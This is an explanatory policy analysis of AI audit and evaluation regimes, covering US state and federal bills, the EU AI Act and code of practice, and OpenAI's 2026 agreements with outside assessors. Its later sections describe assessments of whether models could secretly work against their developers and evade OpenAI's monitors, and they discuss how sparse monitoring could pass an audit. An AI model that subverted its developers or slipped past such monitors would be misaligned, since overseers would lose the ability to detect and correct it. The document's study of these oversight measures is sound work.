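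In both SB 1047 and the Illinois text, the auditor checks compliance with the requirements of the section. SB 1047's section required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and to be able to shut a model down completely, so an auditor would have had to judge whether the company's precautions were reasonable. Illinois kept almost the same wording for the audit clause but attached it to much weaker duties, which leaves the auditor far less to examine.

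SB 1047 would also have had a state agency write binding rules for auditors, and would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report on request. Illinois has neither provision.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, including its audit requirement, on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security.

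Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The July draft would have required annual audits from 2030 to check whether developers had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. This was much weaker than SB 1047, which used a standard of reasonable care and would have started audits four years earlier. Legislators removed the audit requirement before passing the bill in September.

The version of SB 53 that Newsom signed keeps only disclosure requirements. A large developer must describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess risks, and its report on a new model must state the extent of their involvement. If no outsider has tested the model, the developer can apparently comply by saying so. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework, but without an auditor he has to learn of the breach another way, such as from an employee or an incident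 report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 after dropping an early draft's requirement for annual independent audits. The passed bill still had two provisions that an auditor could have used. It required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it prohibited the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

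Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to rewrite it. The March 2026 amendments brought the text close to SB 53 and raised the threshold for coverage to $500 million in revenue. They removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. They also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

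The audit clause was already gone by then, but the amendments removed the standard that would have made a later audit most useful. If New York now copied the Illinois clause, auditors would mostly check whether companies followed their own frameworks.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard because they are so similar. The Illinois audit could therefore have effects outside Illinois. A developer will probably use the same framework in all three states, so if a published Illinois audit report revealed a breach of that framework, California's attorney general could sue over it under SB 53.

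### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither requires companies to undergo audits, although the headline of Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests otherwise. SB 813 expressly provides that it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or hire a verifier, and AB 1405 regulates the auditors.

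SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result, and the companies they assess can't control them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider that the system passed an audit, but isn't bound by that result.

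The bill narrowed considerably before it became law. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, the 2025 version would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and a certificate could have protected the developer in lawsuits. By January 2026, the bill instead created a state commission on AI standards and safety. In a later version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, an audit could still either check compliance with state law or assess a system against an "advanced safety standard". The final law has no commission, and its definition of an audit covers only controls needed to comply with state law.

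Losing the liability protection was probably an improvement, since a developer who could buy protection from lawsuits would have looked for the most lenient certifier. The advanced standard was a greater loss, because an auditor applying it could have assessed whether a system was safe enough, which state law mostly doesn't require.

California's AB 1405 would create a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors could offer, sell or carry out covered audits. People could report misconduct, and a state agency could investigate auditors and remove them from the registry. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, when the agency expected it to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

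Legislators also weakened the bill's independence rules, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they could start salary negotiations once it ends. A general rule against interests that could impair an auditor's independence may cover some of the cases the earlier ban would have, but someone would have to argue each one.

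The two laws may still matter to companies that must be audited elsewhere. An auditor auditing a Californian lab under Illinois law will examine controls that the lab also needs under SB 53, so the auditor might have to register in California from 2029.

### The federal bills

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft that would have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The July bill would require them once a year.

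The FRONTIER Act has two tiers. Large developers must publish a framework and undergo an annual independent compliance audit, as in Illinois. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the framework must also meet federal minimum requirements, so companies would not be completely free to set the standard they are audited against. The same summary describes an under secretary's power to raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Raising them could release companies from the audit without a vote in Congress.

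According to BillTrack50, licensed verification organisations would also assess whether a "very large" developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk. A verifier could not approve Larkspur's one sentence on internal use just because the framework included it. Of the audit proposals since SB 1047, this one comes closest to restoring an auditor's power to judge the precautions themselves. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

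Under a different bill, independent evaluators would conduct periodic reviews and have to report any immediate danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their work, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which draws on Reuters and Politico. The department could then ask a judge to stop the model, but no official could suspend it alone. Going through a court would protect companies from a hasty or political decision, but the delay might be a problem if the danger was immediate.

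Other autumn proposals rely less on outsiders. Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). S. 5601 would require large Pentagon suppliers to report on their own AI security and recertify the information every 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

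None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This would have auditors examine a lab's internal work well before any release. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, so she will have to reintroduce it in January.

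### Proposals to override state law

Congress can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way if they conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no such authority, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

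None of these measures has repealed a state's audit duty. Pressuring legislators can be more effective. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill on safety plans and incident reports for frontier developers. A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

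Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. Depending on its exact terms, the freeze could have delayed the first Illinois audits until at least 2029. The narrower July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Illinois audit might survive if "new" means later than the federal law, but not if it means additional to it.

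The September draft in the Senate would also have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A state could then lose its audit requirement in exchange for a federal power that officials might rarely use.

In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Which law is more protective can be unclear, for example if the federal auditor applies a stricter standard but a state auditor sees more evidence. Courts would probably have to compare the laws clause by clause.

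Under Section 17 of the Illinois law, a developer can comply by following a federal law only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A weaker federal law would therefore not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode the state requirement, and a voluntary arrangement like the White House accord should not qualify.

### The laws and bills compared

The FRONTIER Act entry describes the July 2026 version.

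| Law or bill | Who is covered | What the auditor checks | Access and independence | What the public gets | Start | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Compliance with the bill, including reasonable care | Unredacted materials as needed; state rules for auditors | Redacted audit report | 2026 | Attorney general |
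| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No audit; the July 2025 draft had one against the company's own protocol | No auditor | Framework and reports on new models | 2026; audit in the draft: 2030 | Attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As SB 53 | No audit | No auditor | Framework and reports on new models | 2027 | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | Compliance with Section 10, mostly the company's own framework | "Reasonably necessary" materials; no financial interest; fee not tied to result | Summary and redacted audit report | 2028 | Attorney general; emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
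| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; developers only if they choose an audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | Rules on auditors' independence; no right of access for them in SB 813 | Designation criteria; auditor registry | 2028 and 2029 | Government Operations Agency; referral to attorney general |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Developers above thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending | Compliance; also adequacy for the largest developers | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Summary and redacted audit report | Within a year of enactment, or 90 days after qualifying | Commerce Department |

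### The arguments over the cuts

Opponents of mandatory audits argue that they are being required before anyone knows how to do them. BSA, a software industry group, raised this objection to California's 2026 laws, telling MLex that standards are still developing and that a separate state regime would add fragmentation. New York City's experience supports the first point, since some auditors there tested hiring tools on random numbers. But the objection is weak against SB 813, which doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit and gives the state more than a year to draw up criteria from existing standards. It is stronger against starting full audits immediately, as SB 1047 nearly did.

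The industry also wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, told a December panel that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a reasonable concern about state AI laws in general, but the Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million audit would cost a company at that threshold 0.2% of its revenue. OpenAI's Chris Lehane makes a stronger case for federal rules, arguing that audits involve highly sensitive information, so consistent standards for auditors' qualifications, security and access make sense.

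On the other side, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders in September that audits must be mandatory and independent. It argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to reveal, and pointed to that summer's incidents with AI agents. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objects to waiting for federal action while state laws are frozen.

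OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law weakens the claim that audits are unworkable. Their support is less convincing as evidence that the law is strict, since both companies will write the frameworks their auditors apply. But OpenAI has also endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. For the largest developers, those reviews would test whether the framework is good enough.

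The lack of standards and auditors justified some delay, but it is a weak reason for deleting the audit requirement from SB 53. The draft already gave the industry until 2030 to prepare, and a legal deadline would have encouraged people to train as auditors and develop methods. The lack of standards and auditors also doesn't explain why Illinois officials normally see only a redacted report, or why a Californian auditor no longer has to wait a year before joining the company they audited.

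## Audits and official evaluations under European Union law

The European Union gives outsiders two ways to examine an advanced AI model. A voluntary code of practice calls for companies to bring in external evaluators before they release one. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission demand information from a company and test its model. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies that refuse. Neither measure requires a yearly audit like the one Illinois will require, though a different EU law requires yearly audits of large online platforms.

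### Which models count

The AI Act's strictest rules for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Unlike Illinois law, the Act sets no minimum revenue, so the rules also cover labs with very small sales if they put a model on the EU market.

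The European Commission can also add models that used less computing power. According to its explainer, it may consider factors such as the number of users and the model's access to tools.

The threshold may soon be too low. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or adding other tests. Either change would narrow the jurisdiction of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Theirs is one of the better arguments for narrowing jurisdiction, because an office that has to supervise hundreds of models will probably examine few of them well.

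### What external evaluators are supposed to get

The AI Act requires companies to evaluate models with systemic risk, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but doesn't require companies to use outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

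The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign, objecting that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but it could argue that its own tests are enough.

The final safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, expects "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a model in addition to the company's own staff. Every signatory must consider at least four risks:

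- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The evaluators need expertise in the risk and good information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. They also must not depend on the company financially. A single fee would probably not count as dependence, but earning most of their income from one lab might.

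The company must give evaluators "adequate" access. This can include the model's internal calculations, the reasoning it writes out, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The chapter's glossary does define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so a company can't interpret it as "convenient". But the company first decides what access is appropriate, and an evaluator who disagrees has no quick way to appeal.

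Evaluators can't block a release. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report must explain whether and how the evaluators' findings affected the decision. The Office normally receives it by the day of release, but can let a company acting in good faith send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before any official reads the full report.

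After the release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

### Two ways to avoid an external evaluation

A company can proceed without outside evaluators if it fails to appoint any qualified ones despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption covers a failure to "appoint", which is broader than a failure to find, so a lab that found a good evaluator but couldn't agree on a contract with them might still qualify. OpenAI could not easily claim that it couldn't find an evaluator,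 because four evaluators work inside the company.

There is a second exemption for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose a lab releases a cheaper version of a model it already sells. Outsiders don't have to test the cheaper version for a given risk if it meets these conditions:

1. The lab foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of its general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
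3. The lab knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This is a sensible way to reserve evaluators' time for models that are actually new. A lab's new flagship model will usually not meet the second condition.

The weakness is in the choice of reference model. A company can use any model that was on the market before 10 July 2025, even one that no outsider ever tested, as long as the company knows the model well enough and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. It can use a newer model once it has finished its own assessment of that model and sent the AI Office the report. The chapter does not prevent a company from using one exempt model as the reference for the next.

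*Larkspur's new model scores two points higher than its predecessor on a test of hacking skill. The company calls this a minor increase and skips the external evaluation. The next model scores two points higher again, and Larkspur compares it with the last one. After five releases the score has risen by ten points, and no outsider has tested any of the five.*

The AI Office could object, since Larkspur has to justify each exemption in its report. A simpler fix would be to accept a model as a reference only if outsiders had tested it.

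The exemption also means that a company with a "similarly safe" model doesn't have to give outsiders free access after release or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly update to the AI Office.

### How the drafts changed

The code went through three drafts, and outside testing was among the most contentious subjects. The first draft, from November 2024, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The draft named the AI Office as a possible tester.

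The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) called for companies to have external evaluators ready only "where appropriate". It did include some suggested targets that an outsider could have measured, such as reproducing half of the evaluations that a company relied on for its highest tier of risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such targets.

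The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought that the third draft made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment, but that its safeguards as a whole were much weaker than those in the first. Around the same time, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued that outside assessment should be the default, and that a company should be exempt only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The final text has almost the same exemption, with a search of 20 business days, but it also has the exemption for similar models.

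Soder and Oueslati also wanted assessments to include both a series of tests and an independent review of how the company manages risk. The final chapter requires outsiders to do only the tests. For the company's own procedures, it asks for external assurance "as appropriate". European evaluators can therefore find that a model is dangerous without learning whether the company followed the rules, while an Illinois auditor could find that a company followed the rules without learning whether its model is dangerous.

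### What the code expects of safety boards

The code is more useful to a safety board. Signatories must assign somebody to oversee how the company manages systemic risk, and the code presumes that a company has done this properly if it chooses a committee of directors or a suitable independent body. The executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. The company must give all these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

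OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee seems to meet the first requirement. It less clearly meets the one on resources, since it has no known staff of its own. The AI Office, unlike the public, could ask OpenAI about this. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities, so companies can't easily claim that they didn't know what the code meant.

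### Models that never reach the market

The second draft expected companies to assess a model before deploying it "internally or externally". The final version requires the full assessment, including the external evaluation, "at least before placing the model on the market". A company could therefore use a model on its own servers for months before any outsider had to test it.

Other parts of the code apply earlier, but the company's own staff do all the assessing until the model goes on sale. Companies must run lighter tests at trigger points during development, and may not continue to develop or use a model if they find its risks unacceptable. When the model goes on sale, the report must describe how the company has used it, including for building or checking other models.

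The AI Act is even more limited, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, adds that a company has not put a model on the market if it uses the model only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights.

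The Commission can reply that a model's life cycle starts with training, so its rules cover the development of anything a company eventually sells. That argument is good for a model on its way to release, but much weaker for a research model that the company never means to sell, such as the main one in the Hugging Face attack. If the AI Office had wanted to test that model, it would probably have had to establish its jurisdiction first. Illinois has avoided this problem by covering any sufficiently large model that a developer trains.

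### The Commission's own evaluations

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it can request the documents that a company must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the company complies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement. A company that doesn't answer, or answers misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

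Article 92 lets the AI Office test a company's model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office can do this to check whether the company complies with the Act, if the company's answers were not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

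The words "in particular" make such an alert one example of how an investigation of systemic risk can begin, not a requirement, though Lawfare describes it as the way one begins. The AI Office seems able to investigate on its own initiative, without waiting for a release, an incident or a referral from the company.

The Commission can demand access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint independent experts to do the work. Each request must give its purpose, legal basis and deadline. The article doesn't mention model weights, which outsiders need to study a model's internals independently. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect the weights and the infrastructure that hosts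 the model.

If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The last three measures control a model's availability on the market, so they would be of little use against a dangerous training run. A company that disputes a fine can go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Most safety boards have no comparable way to settle disputes about their powers.

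Staff shortages may limit the AI Office more than the law does. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team working on the Act to grow to 200. They warned that ordinary EU recruitment would lose the best candidates to Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays much more than government usually does and has no regulations to enforce.

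### The first requests for information

In May 2026, the Commission could not yet fine companies and relied on their voluntary cooperation. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that OpenAI had offered access to its cybersecurity features. Anthropic and the Commission had met four or five times but had not yet discussed access to Anthropic's models.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler is a better source for it because he is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU.

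Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and to summarise their training data, while separate requests concerned safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

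The question about external evaluations matters because the AI Office can now compare companies. If one lab gave its evaluators six weeks with a version of its model without safeguards, and another gave them five days with the public product, the second lab will find it harder to call its access adequate. The Office could make this comparison from the documents, without testing either model.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, doesn't have to answer, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. This may not apply to model developers, because the Act has a separate fine for ignoring an Article 91 request.

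Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests came only weeks after a series of security incidents at large labs. OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. It therefore seems not to have insisted that the Commission had no authority over a model it never sold, although it may have notified the EU only as a precaution.

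By early December, there was no public sign that the AI Office had opened an evaluation under Article 92. The office was still working out how outside evaluators should operate. On 27 November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on giving embedded assessors "employee-like access". The call's questions include how an evaluator could widen the scope partway through, who would settle disputes about the scope, and on what grounds a company could redact the report. These are the right questions to ask, but the code answers hardly any of them.

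### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is best known for delaying the rules on high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The Omnibus also changed the AI Office's jurisdiction, mostly by widening it.

The original Act let the Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the underlying model. A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, while the model is the component that generates its answers. The amendments gave the Office sole authority over systems built on the same company's model, with some exceptions, and extended that authority to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems.

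This lets one regulator, the AI Office, examine both the model and the product of a company like OpenAI. Two authorities might each leave a problem to the other, for example when a safe model becomes dangerous because of the tools in the product around it, and having a single regulator makes that less likely. But no second authority can step in if the AI Office is too busy.

The Commission's updated text marks no changes in Article 92, so the package appears to have left the power to evaluate models unchanged. It did not clarify how far that power extends to models that a company uses only internally.

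### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the broadest audit mandate of any law discussed here. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The first audit reports came out in late 2024.

The auditor checks all of the company's duties under the main chapter of the law, from handling complaints to protecting children. One duty is to take reasonable and effective measures against the systemic risks the platform creates, so the auditor has to judge whether those measures are good enough. An Illinois auditor mostly won't have to make that judgment.

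The company must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. If the auditors can't examine something, their report must explain why. As in financial auditing, the law sets the scope of the audit, so if the company refuses access, the report will show a gap.

The company still chooses its auditor, as Facebook did with its privacy assessor. But the auditor can't sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The audit opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month to say how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations, and must justify any that it rejects.

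| | External evaluation under the code | AI Office evaluation | Platform audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | A planned release | Inadequate answers or a suspected systemic risk | The calendar |
| Outsider chosen by | The company | The Commission | The company |
| Access | "Adequate" access to the model and related information | The model, including source code | All relevant data and premises |
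| Result | Advice to the company and a report to the AI Office | Possibly an order to reduce the risk or withdraw the model | A public opinion, to which the company must respond |

Soder and Oueslati use these audits as a precedent for AI. They point out that the EU made them compulsory even though the technology was sensitive and few organisations had experience of assessing it. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can require audits before an auditing profession exists. It provides less evidence about whether the auditors will find the most important problems, because checking every year whether a platform meets its legal duties is quite different from discovering what a new model can do.

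The same company may soon be subject to both kinds of oversight. According to iTnews, the Commission said in April 2026 that it should treat ChatGPT as a large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI would then need a yearly audit of ChatGPT's effects on its users, including their mental health. An auditor with that mandate could examine the case of Larkspur's chatbot and eating disorders, but would have no reason to look at the company's unreleased model.

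## Outside assessors inside the labs: scope set by contract

Outside assessors worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and some studied models the companies had not released. No law required the companies to let them in, so the scope of each assessment depended on what the company would agree to in a contract. The terms differed a great deal, even between assessors at the same company.

### The promises of September 2026

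On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. He promised to let METR and similar groups check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments and how far its models behave as intended, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

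That may be less generous than it sounds, because employees don't all have the same access. At OpenAI, presumably a researcher who trains models can open the training data and a recruiter can't. METR suggested a better measure in October, saying in a passage that Mother Jones quotes that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions", including the training code.

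The labs had reasons to be careful, since an evaluator who has seen one company's research may work with its rivals next month. METR also disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they got nothing sensitive. Both OpenAI and Anthropic worried that outsiders' findings could leak trade secrets, and both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

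### What the White House accord says about auditors

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text of the 29 September accord, in which each company promises to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that will make "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord does not mention employee-like access.

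Under the same text, every signatory must also choose an independent board committee to supervise the outside assessors, the internal auditors and the staff who run the controls. All three report to this committee, which has to make sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

The words "as intended" matter most, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose Larkspur, the invented lab, designs a monitor to read one in every thousand of a model's actions. If the monitor does so, the auditor can report that it operates as intended without asking whether one in a thousand is enough. Facebook's privacy assessor had the same problem with criteria that Facebook had drawn up.

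The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets the companies choose either one, and an evaluator can test a model without checking whether the company follows its own procedures.

The accord is better on timing. The controls have to work "during training and deployment", so the outside auditor's scope starts well before a release. But the text doesn't say that the board committee can halt a model or choose the auditor. A company could grant both powers in the committee's charter.

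Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies will meet regularly to write the testing standards the accord lacks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since the accord does bring in outsiders and says that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

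### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, as ITPro reported. The blog thezvi, which quotes the announcement and Apollo's terms at length, notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September.

The table sets out the public terms. "None found" means that a search turned up no public answer.

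| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | What is going on inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? |
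| Duration | Four months | None found | Six weeks; about eight more intended for early 2027 | None found |
| Systems open to them | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results, monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | Selected models, the alignment tests and their results, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
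| Staff they may speak to | People OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest names | None found | Researchers OpenAI has approved | None found |
| Publication and redaction | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | None found | No public results about models used only internally | Will publish some findings; main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its six researchers will assess four claims, which thezvi lists:

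1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third question would be very hard to study from outside the company, but Apollo can examine only particular models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because the data might look bad. Almost everything worth examining in an AI lab is intellectual property, so Apollo's access depends largely on how often OpenAI uses that exception.

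METR's assessment covers one training run, within which METR can choose its own priorities and design its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which called for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. The two sides have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

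Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests instead of its models. This can reveal design flaws that more testing would not, since a model that passes many badly designed tests may still be dangerous. The second assessment would also show Transluce how test results influence decisions to release a model.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to fix problems. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be very useful without being much of a check on OpenAI, because a consultant can make a model safer without telling the public much about it.

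The agreements clearly expand what OpenAI allowed before. Since GPT-4, according to OpenAI, it had let outsiders test early versions of models before release, usually to assess one capability. The new assessments focus on training and internal use, the stages at which the EU's code of practice requires no outside evaluation. They also involve more work. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, compared with six person-weeks for a pilot in the summer, when two researchers spent three weeks there.

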